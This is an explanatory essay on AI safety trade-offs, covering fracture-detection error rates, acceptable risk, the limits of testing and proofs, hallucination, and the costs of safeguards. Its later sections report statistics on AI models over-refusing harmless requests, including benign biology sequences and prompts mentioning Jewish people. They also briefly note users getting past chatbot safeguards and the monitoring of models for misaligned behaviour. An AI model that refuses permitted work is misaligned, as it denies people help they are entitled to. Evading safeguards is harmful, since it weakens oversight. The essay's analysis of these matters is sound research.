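# Trade-offs in AI safety: whether absolute safety is possible and who should set acceptable error rates

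## What do safety, risk and error rate mean for an AI system?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from harming people, property or the environment. Most safety measures have drawbacks. A filter that stops dangerous requests to a chatbot also stops some innocent ones, and a doctor who double-checks a machine's reading has less time for other patients. A trade-off in AI safety is a choice about how much of a drawback to accept for a given reduction in harm. The subject draws on engineering, statistics, moral philosophy and law, where "safe" and "risk" do not always have the same meanings. Hospital X-rays are a useful example for defining these terms because researchers can count the mistakes.

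### Counting mistakes in an emergency department

Between April and July 2023, the emergency department of MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taipei used an AI system to detect rib fractures on chest X-rays. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's results with radiologists' reports in 20,908 cases, 579 of which had a fracture. The system flagged 431 of these and missed 148. It also flagged 1,357 cases whose reports mentioned no fracture, and correctly left the other 18,972 unflagged.

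A false negative is a problem the system fails to flag, such as a missed fracture, and a false positive is a flag where there is no problem, such as an alarm over a healthy rib. An error rate is the share of cases in which the system errs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which errors and which cases are counted. The 148 misses are 0.7% of all patients, 0.8% of the patients the system cleared, and 26% of the patients with a broken rib. A patient who has just been cleared needs the second figure, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on the system to find fractures needs the third.

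Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't distinguish missed fractures from false alarms. The Taipei system scored 92.8%. A rule that ignored the X-ray and answered "no fracture" every time would have scored 97.2%, because so few of the patients had a fracture. The two errors also harm different patients. According to the protocol of a British trial of fracture-detecting AI, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, missed fractures prolong pain and delay recovery, while wrongly diagnosed ones lead to unnecessary treatment and hospital visits.

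| Outcome | AI system | Always "no fracture" | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture flagged | 431 | 0 | – |
| Fracture missed (false negative) | 148 | 579 | Patient with a broken rib |
| False alarm (false positive) | 1,357 | 0 | Patient without one, and the staff who check |
| No fracture, no flag | 18,972 | 20,329 | – |
| Accuracy | 92.8% | 97.2% | |

The useless rule achieves higher accuracy by placing all of the harm on people with broken ribs. Accuracy is often misleading in this way when a condition is rare. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one product on patients from four hospitals. The product was 98% accurate for collapsed lungs, yet 21 of its 40 alarms for that condition were false.

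The error counts themselves depend on radiologists' reports, which can be wrong. Huang and colleagues rechecked eleven "false alarms" for which a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray, was available. Seven turned out to be real fractures that the reports had left out. The researchers chose those eleven cases partly for their clinical interest, so seven in eleven is not a reliable estimate for all 1,357, but the true number of false alarms is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. Error rates also vary with the setting. The same system had caught 230 of 257 fracture cases (89.5%) in a test set of older X-rays, compared with about 74% in the working department.

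### From error to risk

None of the system's 148 misses changed anyone's treatment, because Huang and colleagues hid its output from the doctors. Whether an error causes harm depends on the rest of the hospital. The central point of *Safety*, a chapter in the software engineering textbook Machine Learning in Production, is that safety belongs to the whole system, so an unreliable model can be part of a safe system if something else catches its mistakes. A more reliable part can also make a system less safe. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A release valve might do more good. A valve, a second reader and a delayed release are all safeguards, meaning measures that lower the chance or severity of harm.

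"Risk" is the most ambiguous of these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings, two of which matter most here. One is a probability, as in the risk of about 26% that the Taipei system overlooks a given fracture. The other is expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, then added together.

As a made-up example, suppose that doctors always follow the system's answer, that a missed fracture causes ten extra days of pain, and that a false alarm does harm equivalent to one day of pain. For every thousand patients, the Taipei system would produce about 7 misses and 65 false alarms, or 135 days of harm. The rule that always answers "no fracture" would produce about 28 misses, or 280 days, so the system would do less harm even though it is less accurate. If a miss caused less than about three extra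 days of pain, the rule would do less harm. The result is only as reliable as the severity estimates, which someone has to supply because they can't be read from the X-rays.

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, use the second kind of definition. Their guide for writers of technical standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a radiologist rereads every X-ray that an AI system has checked, the residual risk includes the chance that both miss a fracture.

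The same vocabulary has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer it to the broader definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. This preference is sensible because the broader definition lets a company count a late product launch as a risk alongside an injured user. However, the probability of harm is much harder to estimate for general-purpose models, whose developers often leave their purpose open, than for a rib-fracture detector, which has one job and a countable set of mistakes.

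### Two meanings of "safe"

In ordinary speech, a safe thing is one that will not hurt anybody. Taken strictly, this is absolute safety, meaning the system cannot cause harm at all. ISO/IEC call this popular understanding a mistake because every product carries some risk, and they prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". They define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The first edition of their guide used a plainer definition, taken from a 1986 guide: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, keeps that wording and adds "caused by the use of AI".

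The idea goes back at least to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). Harold Davis discussed the book that year in *Public safety*, published in Physics Today. He argued that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk but cannot evaluate safety, because the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose the Taipei hospital had let its doctors rely on the system. Under the first definition, the system would be unsafe as long as it could miss a single broken rib and leave someone worse off. Under the second, nobody could say whether it was safe until someone decided how many misses were acceptable. Calling a risk "unacceptable" is a value judgement, which the standards bodies acknowledge by tying tolerable risk to "the current values of society", cost-effectiveness, and a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Habli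 more bluntly treats acceptability as a social notion rather than a technical one, so the first questions are to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations.

Under the second definition, a company or a ministry could make a system "safe" by relaxing its standard, without changing the system. ISO/IEC partly address this by asking for the tolerable level to be reviewed whenever technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable, but that only helps if someone does the review. The definition is still workable, and it is hard to see what could replace it for machines that make mistakes. But anyone who uses it to call a system safe also needs to say what level of risk was accepted and who accepted it.

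### Moving the threshold

Most X-ray systems compute a score as a proxy for the probability of disease and raise an alarm when it passes a set value, called the decision threshold. The scores of sick and healthy patients overlap, since a faint fracture can look much like the edge of a shoulder blade. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more faint fractures but also flags more healthy patients whose X-rays look similar.

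Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tested one system at three thresholds on 200 inpatients at a university hospital in Munich, 93 of whom had fluid around the lungs. The reported percentages imply that the system missed 22 of the 93 and raised 12 false alarms at the developer's threshold. At a lower threshold it missed 6 and raised 36, and at the lowest it missed 1 and raised 57. Accuracy fell from 83% to 79% to 71%, so the most accurate setting was also the one that missed the most patients with fluid.

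Moving a badly placed threshold, however, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Rudolph and colleagues raised the threshold for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, and removed 26 false alarms without missing any more patients with nodules. Only 11 of the 200 patients had nodules, so this result may be luck. Once the threshold is well placed, reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better system or more information about the patient.

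Changing an AI system's threshold has less effect on errors when a person reads the images with its help. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) in Osaka ran one system at two thresholds on images from 375 patients, 119 of whom had fluid around the lungs. On its own, the system had 7 missed cases and 24 false alarms at the lower threshold, and 12 missed cases and 9 false alarms at the higher. When six radiologists read the same images with its help, they missed an average of 12 cases at the lower threshold and 15 at the higher, and their false alarms hardly differed (29 and 31). Radiologists have thresholds of their own, though nobody can look them up. In a comparison on 500 X-rays in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*,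 the AI caught 97% of abnormal findings, against 81% and 83% for two radiologists, but it was far more prone to false alarms.

Someone has to choose the threshold, and at present it is usually the manufacturer. Rudolph and colleagues note that hospitals often cannot adjust it. They propose to stop lowering the threshold once catching another percentage point of disease adds more than one percentage point of extra alarms. Experts on the team agreed on this rule, but the data don't show that a percentage point of each matters equally. Scientists usually guard harder against false positives because they do not want to announce effects that are not there. An airline unsure about an engine has the opposite priority and would rather delay a sound aircraft than fly a defective one.

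### Three kinds of ethics

Moral philosophers approach such a choice in several ways, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every approach has problems when outcomes are uncertain.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person equally. When outcomes are uncertain, utilitarians usually weight each one by its probability. For the X-ray system, this means adding up the expected harm at each threshold, including harm from the extra checks, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. There is a formula for finding that threshold.

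Rights-based ethics starts from claims that each person holds against others, which a better overall outcome does not automatically override. It has difficulty with risk because it must settle how small a chance of violating someone's right still violates it, a question the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974. If every chance counted as a violation, nobody could drive through a town where other people live, so a defender of rights has to explain which risks people may impose on one another and why.

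Contract-based ethics looks for terms that everyone concerned accepts, or would accept under fair conditions. Requiring actual unanimity would give every citizen a veto, so defenders of this approach imagine people choosing the rules before they know their own place in society. John Rawls thought these people would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected well-being, a view close to utilitarianism. In the hospital example, people would choose the threshold before finding out whether their own rib is broken.

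If the Taipei hospital decided to show the alarms to its doctors, it would face three questions. Could better software and more checking bring the risk to zero? If not, how many false alarms, and how much staff time and money, would be acceptable for each additional fracture detected? And should the manufacturer, the hospital, a regulator or the patients decide that?

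## Can an AI system be made absolutely safe?

An AI system that is never switched on cannot hurt anyone, but statisticians, logicians and philosophers have all given reasons to think that a system that does useful work can never be absolutely safe. Some of their reasons support conclusions about what the system will do, and others only about what anyone can know about it in advance.

### How far testing can go

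The obvious way to check that a system never fails is to run it many times. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely, so the highest value they keep satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

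Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule of three because some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim only that the death rate is below 3%. More operations without a death would lower that bound, but no number of them would bring it to zero.

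Civil aviation regulators set a much stricter target, that catastrophic failures of critical equipment should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

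NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait was over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. A system that reads X-rays fits the exception better because a computer can work through stored images much faster than a hospital produces them, although someone still has to know the right answer for each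 image.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to establish that the cars were at least as safe on that measure. Testing therefore works less well for rare harms, which are often the most serious, than for common ones.

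A 2016 commentary on RAND's website, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, concluded that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road. That is roughly what happened. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, Fortune reported that November, and the evidence about their safety came from public roads rather than from a trial beforehand.

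Fixing faults as they appear doesn't overcome the limits of testing. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. They also calculated that after 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester who began with no prior opinion should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000. Much more confidence than that has to come from something other than the test.

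Adding a second system to check the first could reduce errors. If each fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. But some inputs are harder than others, and a radiologist is more likely than average to miss a fracture that was too faint for the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

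All these calculations also assume that the trials resemble real use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that collections of test images almost never do, because their makers gather whatever is convenient, and that adding more images of the same kind doesn't help. The Taipei rib-fracture detector, which did worse in hospital use than on older X-rays, may be an example. People who want a system to fail are a worse problem, since they don't choose their inputs at random. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

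The statistical argument is very strong, but it concerns only what testing can show about a system's safety. A perfect program and one that fails once in a trillion hours would almost certainly produce the same test results. Nobody could have demonstrated by testing that aircraft software meets the one-in-a-billion target, yet *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that investigators have not attributed any recorded commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard.

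### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once, which no amount of testing can. The best-known limit on such proofs is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever opens a certain valve. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

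To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the valve. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P, with no access to the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve only if P eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Rice's theorem shows that no single checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and the proof is trivial for one that only prints "I don't know" and stops. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that safe AI is mathematically impossible. It also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "can't tell". Engineers could refuse to run any program that gets that answer, though they would reject some safe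 programs.

The theorem also has little bearing on a single pass through a neural network of fixed size, because the number of possible inputs is finite and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try. For example, the number of possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels has more than six million digits.

The main obstacle to proving a neural network safe is the amount of computation required. Many networks consist of units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger, so each unit is either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations that computers solve easily, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a solver that avoids checking most of them. It starts with numbers that satisfy the linear equations but may break the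 output rule for some units. It then repairs these violations one by one, and considers a unit's two states separately only when the repairs don't produce an answer.

Katz and colleagues used the solver to prove safety properties of prototype networks, each with about 300 units, for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When a property is proved this way, the network never gives the forbidden output within the stated range of inputs, so there is no failure rate to estimate. This is a narrow kind of absolute safety, and researchers are still extending it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts the solver to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

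But Levy and Perl put the method's practical limit at a few thousand units, far below the size of frontier models, and prefer statistical certification against a failure rate that an authority has set. They also cite Katz and colleagues' result that the verification problem is NP-complete. A dangerous input is therefore quick to confirm once someone has found it, but a fast method for deciding whether any given network has one would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, though nobody has proved that they don't.

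NP-completeness doesn't by itself mean that verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network, but slower growth can still make verification impractical. If, hypothetically, a network of n units took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps to verify, one with a million units would need about 2^50,000 steps.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, cites hardness results like these as one reason the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. That seems too strong for NP-completeness, which describes how the hardest cases behave. Designers can look for networks that are easy cases, as the collision-avoidance networks turned out to be.

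### From the program to the world

Even a complete proof doesn't settle whether the system is safe where people use it. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that "this system is acceptably safe" is a claim of fallible knowledge. Someone with good enough evidence can know it in the ordinary sense, although it could still turn out to be false. They think infallible knowledge is out of reach for AI, partly because developers don't write a neural network's rules themselves, so its behaviour can differ from what they intended, and its inner workings are hard to interpret. Another reason is that the setting can change. In one of their examples, a system that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator might misjudge patients in Tokyo if it was trained on patients in London.

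Much of this is true of any claim about the physical world. Nobody can know for certain that a bridge will stand tomorrow, for example. AI makes the uncertainty larger, perhaps much larger, but uncertainty about whether a system will cause harm is not evidence that it will. Kaas and Habli's argument shows that nobody can be entitled to certainty about an AI system's safety, but not that every AI system is capable of harm.

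Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. For example, the good record of certified aircraft software leaves out accidents in which the software did what its specification required. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. The software was following its design, so a proof that it matched its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

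Proofs can also contain mistakes, although computer checking makes this much less likely. Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They suggested treating proofs and careful development as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults. On this view, perfection is possible and can even be likely, but nobody can be sure that a given piece of software has it.

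### Why some errors are unavoidable

None of these arguments shows that an AI system has to make mistakes. A better argument is that the system may lack the information it needs. Suppose two patients have identical X-rays, but only one has a broken rib, which doesn't show from that angle. A system that gives a firm answer from the X-ray alone will be wrong about one of them, however good the software is. The remedy is to get more information, such as a CT scan, or to decline to answer.

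Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about chatbots. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that base models will produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if the training text contains no errors. They do this by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and sorting statements into true and false. A model can do the second by accepting a statement whenever it assigns it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

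error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

where V/E is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. Both corrections are usually small. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, the model can only sort claims about it by chance and gets about half wrong. The formula then implies that nearly all the dates it states for such people will be wrong too.

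The researchers also estimate how often this will happen. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good guide to how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues deny that this proves chatbots must always make things up. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The formula doesn't rule this out because the system makes no attempt to match the statistics of ordinary text, so δ is large.

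Commercial chatbots go through further training that could teach them to abstain in the same way. According to the researchers, they still guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and scoring 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for a mistake. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. This is a decision threshold like the one on an X-ray system, except that it determines whether the model answers at all.

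Abstaining prevents only the errors that a model can predict. A model that is confident and wrong will still answer, and even if its confidence is accurate, nearly one in ten of the answers that just clear a 90% threshold will be wrong. Hallucination is also a narrower idea than harm. The mathematical framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024, on which this work builds, has no separate test of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A perfectly accurate answer can also help someone make a weapon, so a chatbot that never stated a falsehood would be a great improvement but still not absolutely safe.

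### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the other side with their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which adds three components to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof that the system complies or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The researchers compare the present state of AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

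Despite the name, the approach does not promise absolute safety. As Martinez Suñe pointed out in an online discussion of the proposal, it doesn't require a failure rate of zero, and the specification may itself contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model whose probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step. A plan proven safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this minimum probability is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million, so even a small chance of error can greatly weaken the guarantee if the system runs for long enough.

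Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, colourfully puts the missing knowledge in biology at something like a thousand years of microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for work on the safety of general-purpose AI.

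Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete and can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them explicitly. This is a fair answer to the complaint that models are imperfect, but it is less convincing where people are involved. The researchers suggest representing a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, one critic asked how anybody could do this for human psychology. If the set is too small, real people will do things outside it. If it contains everything someone might do after reading a chatbot's answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them. The approach looks much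 more promising for a machine in a closed setting, such as a pump or a valve, than for a chatbot.

### Removing the hazard

Designers can sometimes avoid these difficulties by making a particular harm physically impossible. If an AI system controls a drug pump whose reservoir never holds a lethal dose, no software error can deliver one from a single filling, and nobody needs to predict what the software will do. But the small reservoir doesn't protect a patient who gets too little of the drug, or one whose nurse refills the pump too soon.

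A less drastic option is to keep the critical part of a system simple enough to check. *Design for Validation* argues for designing a system from the start so that engineers can validate it rigorously, and treats the Airbus A320 as a warning. Britain's aviation authority certified the aircraft even though its head of avionics, Brian Perry, acknowledged that the authority could not fully verify some aspects of the software.

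At the extreme, designers can cut a system off from the world. Doctors never saw the Taipei detector's output, so its misses did no harm, but its correct alarms didn't help anyone either. Doing nothing isn't always harmless. A detector that raises no alarms does no damage in a hospital where radiologists read every X-ray. But if the hospital has cut the radiologists' hours because it has a detector, patients will suffer from the missing alarms, and whether the system caused their suffering is partly a matter of definition.

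Absolute safety is achievable for a precisely stated property of a small program, and for a single hazard that designers can remove from a machine, as long as the description of the program or machine is correct. It is not achievable for a system that gives firm answers from incomplete information to users who act on them, because some answers will be wrong and some of the errors will hurt people. The case of general-purpose AI that acts in open settings is less certain. There is no proof that such a system must eventually cause harm, but nobody knows how to build a useful one that cannot, or how to recognise one if it were built.

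## Does making an AI system safer always cost something?

The view that AI safety is always a matter of trade-offs rests on a short argument:

1. Whatever safeguards a system has, some residual risk remains.
2. Each further cut in that risk uses up something of value.
3. Therefore someone has to choose where to stop cutting.

The first premise has exceptions, such as a small program with a proven property, but it holds well enough for chatbots and X-ray readers.

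The second premise is more doubtful. According to *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019), a paper about protecting research data, improvements to security "almost always carry a cost in usability and performance". The word "almost" allows for exceptions, and a single exception makes the premise false. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, makes a broader claim about the filters that screen chatbot traffic. It describes nearly every design choice as a way to save time or computing and adds that "each buys its saving with a loss elsewhere", but the record of those filters doesn't support that claim.

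The conclusion still holds if the second premise is weakened to the claim that improvements without trade-offs run out at some point. After that, someone must either give something up for more safety or accept the remaining risk, though the choice doesn't have to be deliberate. A hospital that leaves an X-ray system on the manufacturer's threshold has accepted a certain rate of missed fractures, even if nobody there has thought about it.

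### What safeguards use up

The most visible drawback of making an AI system safer is that it refuses some useful requests. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They pass suspicious requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. To avoid helping anyone build a biological weapon, Anthropic set them to catch most requests related to biology and chemistry, which included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. An answer from the weaker model is still more useful to people than a refusal.

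Safeguards also delay benefits. In April, Anthropic gave the first model of Fable's class only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and everyone else waited about two months while Anthropic developed the classifiers. Later in June, the US government, apparently worried that someone had found a way around the safeguards, issued a directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for all its customers. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. How much a delay matters depends on what people would have done with the system. For example, delaying a driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers could lead to more deaths.

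Money and computing are easier to measure, though companies don't always publish the figures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost of this monitoring only as "significant".

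Monitoring also reduces privacy. For models of Fable's class, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. The company promises not to train new models on this data and logs each time an employee views it. It keeps the data partly to spot misuse that shows up only across many requests and partly to reduce false positives. Customers therefore give up some privacy partly to reduce another drawback of safety measures, needless refusals.

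Finally, making a system safer can move risk elsewhere. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* warns that organisations increase risk when they routinely treat data as more sensitive than it is, because researchers work around the rules. Similarly, users of a strict chatbot can switch to a lax one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. On one benchmark, some gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of toxic prompts and another to almost 30%. They didn't measure how many people switch after a refusal, so it is hard to say how much of a strict model's safety is lost this way.

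### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, usually called over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives rates for several models on harmful and harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model with and without the system prompt, or standing instructions, from its consumer site claude.ai. In the table, an unsafe answer is one that helped with the requested harm.

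| Model | Unsafe answers, model alone | Unsafe answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, model alone | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they prevented about 49 unsafe answers per thousand harmful requests and caused three or four refusals per thousand harmless ones. Harmless requests are presumably far more common, though. If they outnumbered harmful ones by a thousand to one, the instructions would cause about 70 needless refusals for each unsafe answer they prevented. That might still be worthwhile, depending on how bad the unsafe answers are.

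These rates leave out the classifiers, which Anthropic switched off for the tests. At Fable 5's launch, the classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions, so a Fable user was probably more likely to trigger a classifier than to be refused by the model itself. The test rates also don't apply to all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with drugs or weapons.

Specialists can fare much worse than the average user. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which Claude models had to screen a mix of toxins and benign biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet 5 also refused more of the toxins (82.8% against 76.4%), but that gap is within the margin of error.

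Refusals of harmless prompts also affect some ordinary users more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer someone who had written that they were proud to be Jewish. The stated reason was that its reply might seem discriminatory.

Some developers don't publish figures like these. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives safety scores only as changes from the previous model and describes unjustified refusals as "low", so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the model refuses.

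### The frontier of attainable combinations

AI systems can be compared by their rates of unsafe answers and over-refusal. A system is on what economists call the Pareto frontier if no other attainable system does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Developers have to accept more of one error to reduce the other only if their system is already on this frontier. Otherwise, they can reduce at least one without increasing the other.

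Five of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested show the difference:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen does better than Llama on both measures, so replacing Llama with Qwen would give a safer model that also refuses less often. Airavata is further from the best trade-offs these models achieve. It refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives more unsafe answers than any other model here except DeepSeek.

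Among these five, the frontier runs from DeepSeek through Qwen to Falcon, and each further reduction in unsafe answers brings more added refusals. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen cuts unsafe answers by almost 30 percentage points and adds half a point of refusals. Moving from Qwen to Falcon removes the last 0.16 points of unsafe answers and adds nearly nine points of refusals. These are separate models from different developers and may differ in other ways that matter to a buyer. The counts of unsafe answers also varied a good deal with the AI model that graded them, but the gap between Qwen and Airavata is much too large to be explained by grading differences.

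Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.032). A trade-off can still exist, because better training can lower both rates while added caution lowers one and raises the other, and these effects can cancel out in a mixed group of models. In Anthropic's figures, adding instructions to a given model always lowered one error rate and raised the other, but on claude.ai Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both.

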